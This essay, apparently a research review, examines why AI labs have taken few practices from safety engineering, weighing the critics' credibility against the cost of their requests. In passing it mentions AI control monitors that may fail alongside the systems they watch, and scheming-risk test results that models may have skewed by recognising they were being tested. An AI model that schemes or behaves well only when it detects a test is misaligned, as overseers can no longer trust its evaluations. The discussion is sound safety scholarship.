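Akhil Bhardwaj's essay *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in Live Science on 24 October, is more directly about how an industry can police itself. Bhardwaj describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model, others may feel compelled to follow or take it as permission. Bhardwaj points to the nuclear industry as one that managed to regulate itself, but still considers government regulation essential.

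Comparing AI labs to nuclear operators is useful but may be too hopeful. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. At the time, most of them did not compete for the same customers, and a federal regulator could shut down their plants. AI labs compete directly, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

### What brought the assessors in

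Safety engineers had asked for independent checks long before 2026, and Campos proposed an independent risk panel in 2023. But there is little evidence that their arguments led to the autumn arrangements. Anthropic cited banking as its precedent and said the public needs a way to hold the company accountable without seeing its secrets. That reasoning is closer to the case for financial audits than to the engineers' concern that developers overlook their own mistakes. Amodei also wanted assessors to verify any promises to slow down.

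The essays by Robinson and Bhardwaj came too late to explain the decision. Anthropic and Altman had both promised embedded assessors in September.

The incidents of summer 2026 better explain the timing, although outside checks were already expanding. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and was testing the company's monitoring from the inside by March 2026. Brundage and colleagues, who included staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their proposals in January 2026. Within a few months of the July break-in at Hugging Face, the companies offered much deeper access.

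The prospect of legislation probably mattered too, especially at OpenAI. Rubio-Licht reports that by mid-September the company was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require labs to embed outside evaluators. An August article in Fortune (2026) had argued that the bill would create a market for independent verification. OpenAI ties its pilot to the White House agreement, which also had a political purpose. According to Japan Today, the executives offered outside analysts as part of a plan for self-regulation instead of government rules.

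METR and similar groups had thus worked out much of the method before the incidents made it urgent, and politics gave the companies another reason to act. Safety engineering deserves some indirect credit. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation certification as one model for independence, though they draw more on financial auditing. Two of Brundage's co-authors came from SaferAI, Campos's organisation.

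## Are machine learning researchers closed to other fields?

The safety engineers in this debate mostly understand learned systems, so ignorance of the technology does not explain why AI labs have taken so little of their advice. Another possible explanation is that machine learning researchers are insular and ignore what other fields know. Insularity can take several forms, and a researcher may show one without the others.

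| Form of insularity | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Not reading earlier work | Reference lists omit safety engineering where it is plainly relevant |
| Citing without using | The references are there, but the research would have been the same without them |
| Reinventing | Researchers present an old method under a new name and do not credit the older version |
| Excluding practitioners | Safety engineers with relevant work cannot get into conferences, author teams or jobs |

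Informed disagreement and lack of time can both look like insularity from outside. A researcher who describes STPA accurately and explains why it would not help is not being insular, even if the explanation is wrong. Lack of time is more likely than insularity when researchers also skip slow procedures in their own field, such as peer review.

### The charge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares AI safety research with real accidents. It starts from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues sorted the ways a machine learning system might cause accidents into a short list of technical problems.

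One problem on that list is safe exploration, or how a system can avoid doing harm while it is still learning. Raji and Dobbe's example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, during a test drive in March 2018. The human operator had been looking at a phone. An AI safety researcher might class this as "absent supervision" and try to design a car that copes without a supervisor. American accident investigators instead found that Uber's managers could check afterwards how their operators had behaved but rarely did, and they blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla in a fatal 2016 crash had what AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, meaning that the driver could override it, but the driver had come to rely on the automation and did not react.

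Raji and Dobbe also discuss IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from accessing patient records, so its recommendations came from medical guidelines and published studies. When a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

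Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers often neglect practical engineering work such as specification, validation, integration and maintenance, even though safety problems are often easiest to address there. The accidents they studied support this conclusion, since Amodei's list has no obvious place for managers' failure to supervise their staff. But they chose the accidents to match that list, and it was the only list they examined. They also did not ask what Amodei and his co-authors had read, so they did not establish why the list leaves such problems out.

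Other critics have studied the field's culture. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student could find a job in the field this way without ever meeting a safety engineer. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore other communities in depth, so their study explains how the field could have become closed to engineers but does not show that it did.

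Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* has more direct testimony, though about the distance between AI safety researchers and academic machine learning. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Only the first reason clearly shows insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

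Lack of time is therefore part of the explanation. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the work they cite on AI safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, which they also attribute to the field's speed. But lack of time is a poor excuse for a whole company, since a large lab could easily pay one person to read the standard works on hazard analysis and summarize them for everyone else.

Bloomfield and Rushby were already writing about AI assurance in the 1980s, long before the labs needed it. But the age of that work is limited evidence that machine learning researchers were closed to other fields. At the time, "AI software" mostly meant expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand, so a researcher training neural networks could reasonably have expected to find little of use in that early work.

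### Do they read safety engineering?

Some of the best evidence that machine learning researchers draw on other fields comes from critics. Feakins and colleagues found some use of safety engineering in every article on AI safety cases they surveyed. Articles on this topic were bound to use some, however, because the safety case comes from safety engineering and anyone who writes about it has to cite somebody from that field.

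Researchers with no such obligation cite safety engineering too. The safety chapter of Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Zachary Kenton, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, has a section on it that covers FMEA, STPA and normal accident theory, which holds that some accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, cites Raji and Dobbe along with work on aviation and hospital safety. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2023 proposal by Laura Weidinger and colleagues for evaluating AI that was "inspired by a system safety approach". According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety researchers have responded to critics by broadening their field to include system safety.

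These works are all about safety, unlike most machine learning papers, and for the wider field there are only general citation counts. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) found that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced language models, increasingly cite one another and draw on fewer other fields, though by 2022 their rate of citing their own field had only reached the average for all fields. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) found that machine learning and natural language processing had the strongest preference for recent work among the fields it compared, but did not settle whether insularity or rapid growth was the cause. Either way, researchers with this preference would miss much of safety engineering, whose standard works are often decades old.

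Two larger studies measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score about 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score just for not mentioning the other field, and a paper on a new training method, for example, may have had no reason to mention it.

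In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. But just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so they were less specialised than their choice of co-authors suggests.

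If AI safety researchers have this little contact with AI ethics researchers, who often attend the same conferences, they probably have even less with railway or nuclear engineers, though nobody seems to have measured that directly. The charge that machine learning researchers don't read outside their field is false for those who write about AI safety cases and risk management. It is probably true of most people who train models, but it would be equally true of most specialists in other fields. It matters mainly for people whose job is to manage risk.

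### Do they use what they cite?

Google DeepMind's chapter covers FMEA and STPA in one paragraph, which notes that it is unclear whether anyone has used them in practice on machine learning. The chapter then analyses advanced assistants by separating failures of ability from failures in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal, with no visible use of either method.

But the chapter explains why. It accepts that some of software safety engineering applies to AI, but argues that developers can't rely on it alone because people program the control structure of ordinary software, whereas an AI system learns its own. It adds that a learned structure is hard to check for completeness and that its faults are hard to locate and fix. This is informed disagreement, and a rare example of people at a lab giving their reasons in print. The argument is weaker against STPA than against code inspection,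 since much of an STPA control structure consists of managers, operators and monitors rather than anything the AI system has learned. The chapter is also slightly careless in describing Rismani's 2022 study as a survey of machine learning researchers, since most of the people interviewed had other jobs.

OpenAI's record is harder to defend, because the company has not publicly explained why its later framework left out most of the Codex team's hazard analysis. Here and in the AI safety cases the engineers criticized, somebody had clearly read the older work, but it changed the vocabulary more than the procedure.

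In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tested whether researchers had adopted independent verification, an engineering habit. None of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The standard is also rather unfair to new work, because a paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, although an outside red team could have tested the claims before publication. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, so these researchers were fairly open about their doubts even though they had not asked outsiders to test their claims.

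The form of insularity with the most evidence is citing other fields' work without using it. This criticism applies more to the labs' procedures than to individual researchers, some of whom have given reasons for their choices.

### Do they reinvent old methods?

Complaints about reinvention are common, but they usually come from other fields. Researchers in natural language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, tend to "rediscover" existing methods because they avoid mainstream venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the same thing can happen between AI safety and AI ethics when each group keeps to its own agenda.

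AI control is the clearest candidate for a case where machine learning researchers reinvented an idea from safety engineering. They independently developed their own version of the guard, a monitor that watches another system. People who reinvent an idea may also have to relearn its known weaknesses, such as that a monitor can fail in the same situations as the system it watches.

Different vocabularies make even open-minded researchers more likely to miss work from other fields. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" have different meanings in different communities. Feakins and colleagues think that what alignment researchers call a threat model is roughly what engineers call a hazardous event. An AI researcher who searched for earlier work on threat models would find work on computer security and miss most of safety engineering.

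The labs have borrowed a good deal from other fields. Threat models and red teams came to them through computer security. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and its embedded assessors on bank examiners. But the labs have mostly chosen fields that deal with hostile people and dangerous materials, which was sensible when their main fear was misuse. That choice left them with less to draw on when their own agents began to cause unintended harm, the kind of harm hazard analysis is meant to address.

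There is limited evidence that machine learning researchers reinvented other fields' ideas without crediting them, and much of what looks like reinvention was borrowed from other sources.

### Do they keep safety engineers out?

Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, organised the 2024 conference for which Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper. In the call for submissions, the institute asked how companies could adapt best practices from other industries.

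The event was closed, with room for 90 people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request explains that priority went first to staff of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, then to specialist researchers, such as experts in risk modelling. A later *Response* (2024) from the department names 44 other organisations. At least four have long experience of safety-critical systems: City University of London, the University of York, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The list also includes the AI Now Institute, where Raji and Dobbe wrote their critique. Four out of 44 is a small share, but the organisers plainly did not exclude engineers.

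Safety engineers also helped with the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). John McDermid of York, a software safety specialist and co-author of the BIG argument for AI safety cases, was one of its 24 senior advisers. Shalaleh Rismani, who led the studies of FMEA and STPA, was one of four core writers. Mylius and Campos were among the informal reviewers.

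Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, publicly criticised the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety. The editors of the report's next edition still wanted Dobbe's comments. Raji had helped write the edition that Dobbe criticised.

Being listed as a contributor proves that someone had access, but it is little evidence that they had influence. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. The report is also a scientific review for governments and has no power over what a lab does.

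Informal barriers may matter more. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, people have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good material on LessWrong, which is more open. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough. An engineer with 30 years in aviation would start from much the same place as a student, but so would a professor of machine learning. Campos's 2023 critique did appear on LessWrong, where Hubinger answered it.

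The evidence about hiring is the weakest. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in August 2026, examines job advertisements in AI safety and describes the field as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, non-profits and governments, held together by researchers with mixed credentials. That fits careers like Khlaaf's, but nobody seems to have counted the safety engineers at AI labs or the applicants the labs rejected.

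Machine learning conferences and author teams do not generally exclude people from other fields. The public evidence is too poor to judge whether safety engineers have any say in decisions inside the labs.

### How well do safety engineers use machine learning research?

The critics' own reading is uneven. Raji and Dobbe posted their paper in January 2024, but it cites nothing newer than 2020, and its main target was from 2016. By the time they posted it, AI safety researchers had partly answered their critique. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a 2022 list of open problems by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that includes "systemic safety", the safety of the larger setting in which people use an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby overlooked Anthropic's description of its filters as defence in depth, and Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed autonomous misbehaviour as speculative shortly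 before it became well documented.

Feakins and colleagues do much better, and know the AI safety literature well enough to build on it. The example argument in their paper rests on 12 works from that literature, several only months old at the time, on subjects such as automated audits and removing dangerous material from training data.

They are less careful about how much it proves. They report that OpenAI and Apollo Research could cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1% with deliberative alignment, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. Those percentages come from tests, and if some models behaved well because they recognised the tests, the true risk fell by less. The passage does not mention that possibility, although safety engineers would normally ask whether a test resembles real use.

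The most useful findings have generally come from the critics who worked most closely with AI researchers' own material, such as Mylius and the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

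## What made a critic credible

Few people at an AI lab have time to check a long critique of their risk management point by point. They may instead judge whether to listen by credibility signals, which are visible features of the critic such as credentials or a job inside a lab. These signals can lead them to trust a famous critic who knows little about the question or dismiss one without standing who is right.

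In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) argues that people are experts in a field only if they have enough of its evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Ballantyne thinks that people who call someone an expert on a whole discipline are usually describing that person's social standing rather than their competence.

### Judging outside one's field

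An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without being competent there. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for diseases. Medical researchers tested the idea and found it did not work. Pauling's chemistry prize was good evidence of his competence in chemistry, but not in medicine.

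Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One such question is whether a lab manages the risks of a language model well enough. Answering it requires knowing how the lab trained and tested the model, and how organisations find and control hazards. Most people on both sides of this dispute are therefore trespassing to some extent.

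People trained in one field may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. An engineer who is good at hazard analysis but has not read the latest incident reports lacks evidence, and can fix that by reading them. Learning to judge whether a test is convincing takes longer. The York researchers showed a lack of this skill when they used test results on scheming uncritically. Similarly, an AI researcher who has read about STPA but never carried one out lacks practical skill in hazard analysis.

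Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add. An AI researcher who says this about aircraft safety needs to know a fair amount about aircraft safety first.
- The trespasser's own evidence already settles the question. This is seldom believable while specialists are still arguing.
- The trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Safety engineers mostly depend on this defence.

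Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1908 experiment, which other psychologists repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Ballantyne points out that this advantage might no longer hold in a liquid with different properties. Skills generally transfer less well the more the new setting differs from the old one, and even slight changes can prevent transfer. A good record in aviation is therefore not enough. Ballantyne would want to see a record in the new field, which the trials of STPA on AI systems have begun to provide.

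AI researchers who judge risk management have to meet the same standard. Deciding that a risk is "low" is risk analysis, and skill at training models is no evidence of skill at that. Their colleagues may not notice that they are working outside their expertise, because the company has made these judgments part of the job.

Ballantyne recommends that experts who comment on another field learn that field or hold less confident opinions about it. Working with someone from the field can also help. Experts can also stay within their own field by making conditional claims. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that if a component is weakly assured, it should have a backup, and they can defend this without settling how neural networks work. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think experts can justify commenting outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognised,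 but that those who do so justifiably must also know how, and to whom, to defer.

### Fluency without practice

A critic who has never trained a model may still understand the people who do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, which means knowing a field well enough to discuss it with specialists without being able to do their work. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* introduced the distinction in 2002.

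Collins is the standard example. From the mid-1990s, Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins, drawing on a dissenting LIGO scientist, doubted that a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build detectors 100 times as long. Barish replied that the prototype had already reached the necessary sensitivity and that the rest was engineering. Collins could not have built either machine but could follow the reply and dispute it, although this ability did not make the dissenting scientist right.

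To reach this level in machine learning, a safety engineer would need to discuss how testers elicit a model's best performance, or why a test that finds no problems may mean little, much as a researcher would. Collins and Evans think people learn to do this through long immersion in specialists' conversation. They also suspect that the fluency decays without continued contact, which would probably happen quickly in AI. An AI researcher would need to be able to talk through a hazard analysis just as easily with people who do them for a living. Campos had some exposure of this kind on standards committees.

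Collins and Evans warn against using the term "interactional expertise" to justify joining technical debates, because somebody first has to establish that the person has that expertise. In *Expertise revisited II*, they add that it is rarely relevant when citizens intervene in public decisions about technology. Their 2002 paper also separates expertise from political rights. A person fluent in both fields might estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than almost anyone, but would have no special right to decide how high a chance the public should bear. Starr made the same distinction for nuclear power.

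### Six signals and three rival explanations

Six signals could plausibly have affected how labs and AI researchers treated the critics.

- Credentials in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby helped to invent the structured safety case, and the York group has long experience with it.
- Work inside a lab. Insiders know what really happens there, but they may also have loyalties or grievances. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, once praised the company and added, "but I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will".
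- Fluency in machine learning. This is a form of competence, but outsiders often judge it by vocabulary.
- Concern about catastrophic risk. Many AI safety researchers share this concern and may trust a critic who has it too.
- A government host. Bloomfield and Rushby had one in Britain's AI Safety Institute.
- Tone. A polite critic may find it easier to get a hearing.

A lab might also act on a request for reasons unrelated to who made it. The request may be easy to meet, or useful to the lab or a group within it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of frontier safety frameworks, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. Employees who wanted more safety work could use such a policy whatever they thought of safety engineers. A law, an accident or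 public anger may also leave the lab little choice.

If each of these nine factors were either present or absent, they could combine in 512 ways, but there are only six critics or groups to compare. Most conclusions about which factors mattered are therefore inferences from a few cases whose causes are hard to separate.

### What researchers have said about critics

Direct evidence is scarce because researchers seldom explain why they trust or discount someone. In his reply to Campos, Hubinger tentatively attributed their disagreement to different forecasts, not to qualifications. He thought Campos expected AI to advance so quickly that governments would never get another chance to improve their rules.

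The most direct exchange began inside OpenAI in 2021, when Joshua Achiam, later the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that people worried about existential risk had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale. Achiam shared their worry but called this rejection "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later, he asked for hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable error tolerances for different uses of AI.

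The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes answered in a 2026 post, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do the work of the most capable people. Byrnes begins with his credentials, about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a solar probe. He did not work on those projects and says he is "not really an expert".

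Byrnes argues that engineers can make a sensor reliable because they know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters. He says nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did, because its value would come from doing things no one had thought of. He writes that anyone who believes otherwise is "utterly failing to imagine a world with actual AGI". This resembles the charge that critics don't understand AI, but Byrnes aimed it at someone who worked at OpenAI.

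He still considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and he blames AI companies for racing ahead without them. He thinks the companies lack the ability, culture and time for such engineering, and mostly don't want to do it. If he is right, more credible critics would not have changed much.

One commenter guessed that Achiam held "a particularly niche view", but still thought engineers' methods could make narrower tasks more reliable, and mostly debated that point with Byrnes. Another offered credentials, describing a background in reliable computer systems before giving an opinion. The discussion shows how a few interested people argue in public, but reveals little about what managers at a lab find convincing.

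An experiment would provide much better evidence. Researchers could give lab staff the same two-page critique, tell half that a nuclear engineer wrote it and half that a former colleague did, and ask them how seriously the lab should take it.

### The critics compared

Khlaaf appears twice below because her position changed between the two critiques.

| Critic | Main signals | Main request | Likely cost to a lab | Outcome by December 2026 |
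|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf, on Codex (2022) | Safety engineer; worked with OpenAI's staff | Hazard analysis of one product | Moderate | The team did the analysis; OpenAI's later framework left out most of it |
| Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) | Khlaaf's engineering background; outside the labs; accusatory tone | Risk limits that society sets, and assessment for each military use | Very high | No sign that a lab adopted it |
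| Campos (2023) | Concern about catastrophe; work on standards; sharp tone | Numerical limits, a systematic search for risks, an independent panel | High | Prominent replies; no numerical limits; some disclosure and outside review later |
| Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) | Decades in assurance; government host; mostly mild tone | Analysis of whole systems, guards, assurance cases | High | No known public reply from a lab; Bloomfield advised on and reviewed AI safety cases |
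| York group (2026) | Safety case expertise; close reading of AI research | Safety cases from design to retirement | Fairly high | No known reply to the critique; McDermid advised an international report |
| Mylius (2025) | Familiarity with AI control; modest tone | A small trial of STPA beside existing methods | Low | Citations from researchers; no published trial at a lab |
| Robinson (2026) | Senior safety role at OpenAI | Layers of protection and slower planning | High | Wide press coverage; a general answer from OpenAI |

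The engineers Bloomfield and Rushby asked for the layered protection that older industries use, as did Robinson. No lab is known to have replied publicly to the two engineers. Robinson's essay appeared on 3 October 2026, and by the next day newspapers in several countries had carried reports on it from Reuters, Bloomberg and Agence France-Presse.

Journalists treated Robinson's time at OpenAI as his main credential but described his role differently. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) calls him a "safety leader", while The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) calls him a "safety employee". *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, describes him as a former engineer, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*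 (2026) says he had led transparency work on the safety team. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, making him one of its longest-serving employees.

That experience made Robinson a good witness to how OpenAI works, but Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger background for judging whether nuclear methods would suit the company. Robinson's position explains only part of the difference in how the two critiques were received, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened between them and a magazine essay reaches more people than a conference paper.

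The coverage has not visibly changed what OpenAI does. Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which hardly addresses the objection. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes Robinson's request for "careful, time-consuming planning", so the extra time was part of the request. Two months is also a short time to judge the result.

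Campos had far weaker engineering credentials than Bloomfield and Rushby, but drew answers from Hubinger and Christiano, even after calling the labs' policies "a pretty toxic meme". It may have helped that Campos shared Hubinger and Christiano's worry about catastrophe and, perhaps more importantly, posted on a forum they both used, where anyone could reply underneath. Answering a conference paper means writing a separate piece. Even the York researchers, who named the people they disagreed with, seem to have had no published answer.

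In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies of "safety revisionism" and of taking life-or-death decisions away from the public. Mylius, writing the same year, was friendlier and offered STPA as a complement to the labs' own methods. To limit the work involved, Mylius suggested that companies start with the worst losses, and expected language models to do part of the analysis. No lab has published a trial of STPA in response. Unless a lab has run one privately, the friendly tone and limited workload were not enough to get STPA tried.

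### The same critic inside and outside a lab

Khlaaf's case comes closest to a test of how much working with a lab helps a critic, because her engineering background was the same inside and outside. Working with OpenAI, she led a hazard analysis of a real product. Achiam was one of her co-authors, so at least one person there already wanted her expertise. Ballantyne would call this arrangement an easement. As outside critics, she and Myers West have had no visible effect on the labs' procedures.

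Much else had changed by then. A hazard analysis helped OpenAI with a product it wanted to release, whereas limits set by the public could keep a product out of a profitable market. The later paper was also harsher and dismissed dangers that many people at the labs took seriously. Working inside OpenAI probably helped Khlaaf get the work done, but it did not make the method last.

The outcomes of Campos's requests are more informative. One critic made them all in a single post, so credibility doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. Labs ignored the request for numerical limits, but Anthropic later began to publish the remaining risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors. These changes did not result from the post, but they show that the labs' response depended heavily on what critics asked for.

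Outside pressure is a better explanation than credibility for the labs' decision to admit the assessors in autumn 2026, because safety engineers had not become noticeably more credible by then.

### Why the safety case spread and numerical limits did not

Safety cases had some credible supporters, including a government institute, AI safety researchers and assurance specialists such as Bloomfield and Khlaaf. Most of those who proposed numerical limits to the labs were outside critics.

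But respected people also supported numerical thinking. Christiano, for example, used probabilities to discuss the value of the labs' policies. Khlaaf supported both safety cases and quantified limits, so her reputation cannot explain why the labs adopted only one.

What the critics asked labs to do explains their reception better. A lab that writes a safety case can choose the objective, state it in words and decide when to begin. The finished case helps the lab justify a release and show governments that it is keeping its promises. A numerical limit makes failure obvious and may force the lab to wait while its rivals carry on. If a lab planned six releases a year, and each had an independent one in five chance of not meeting the limit in time, the lab would have a 74% chance of at least one delay every year.

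The drawbacks of strict limits also grow quickly. One commenter on Byrnes's post, who had worked on large cloud systems, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, or one failure in 1,000, each further step requires far greater sacrifices in money, features and speed of change.

The labs were similarly selective about the safety case. They accepted the structured argument, which is useful to them and takes fairly little effort. They mostly left out the parts that would restrict them, such as starting the safety case before training and defining an acceptable level of risk, although the same specialists had recommended all of it. That the labs chose on this basis is an inference, since no lab has explained the choice in those terms, and some researchers sincerely believe that putting a number on acceptable risk would give a false impression of rigour.
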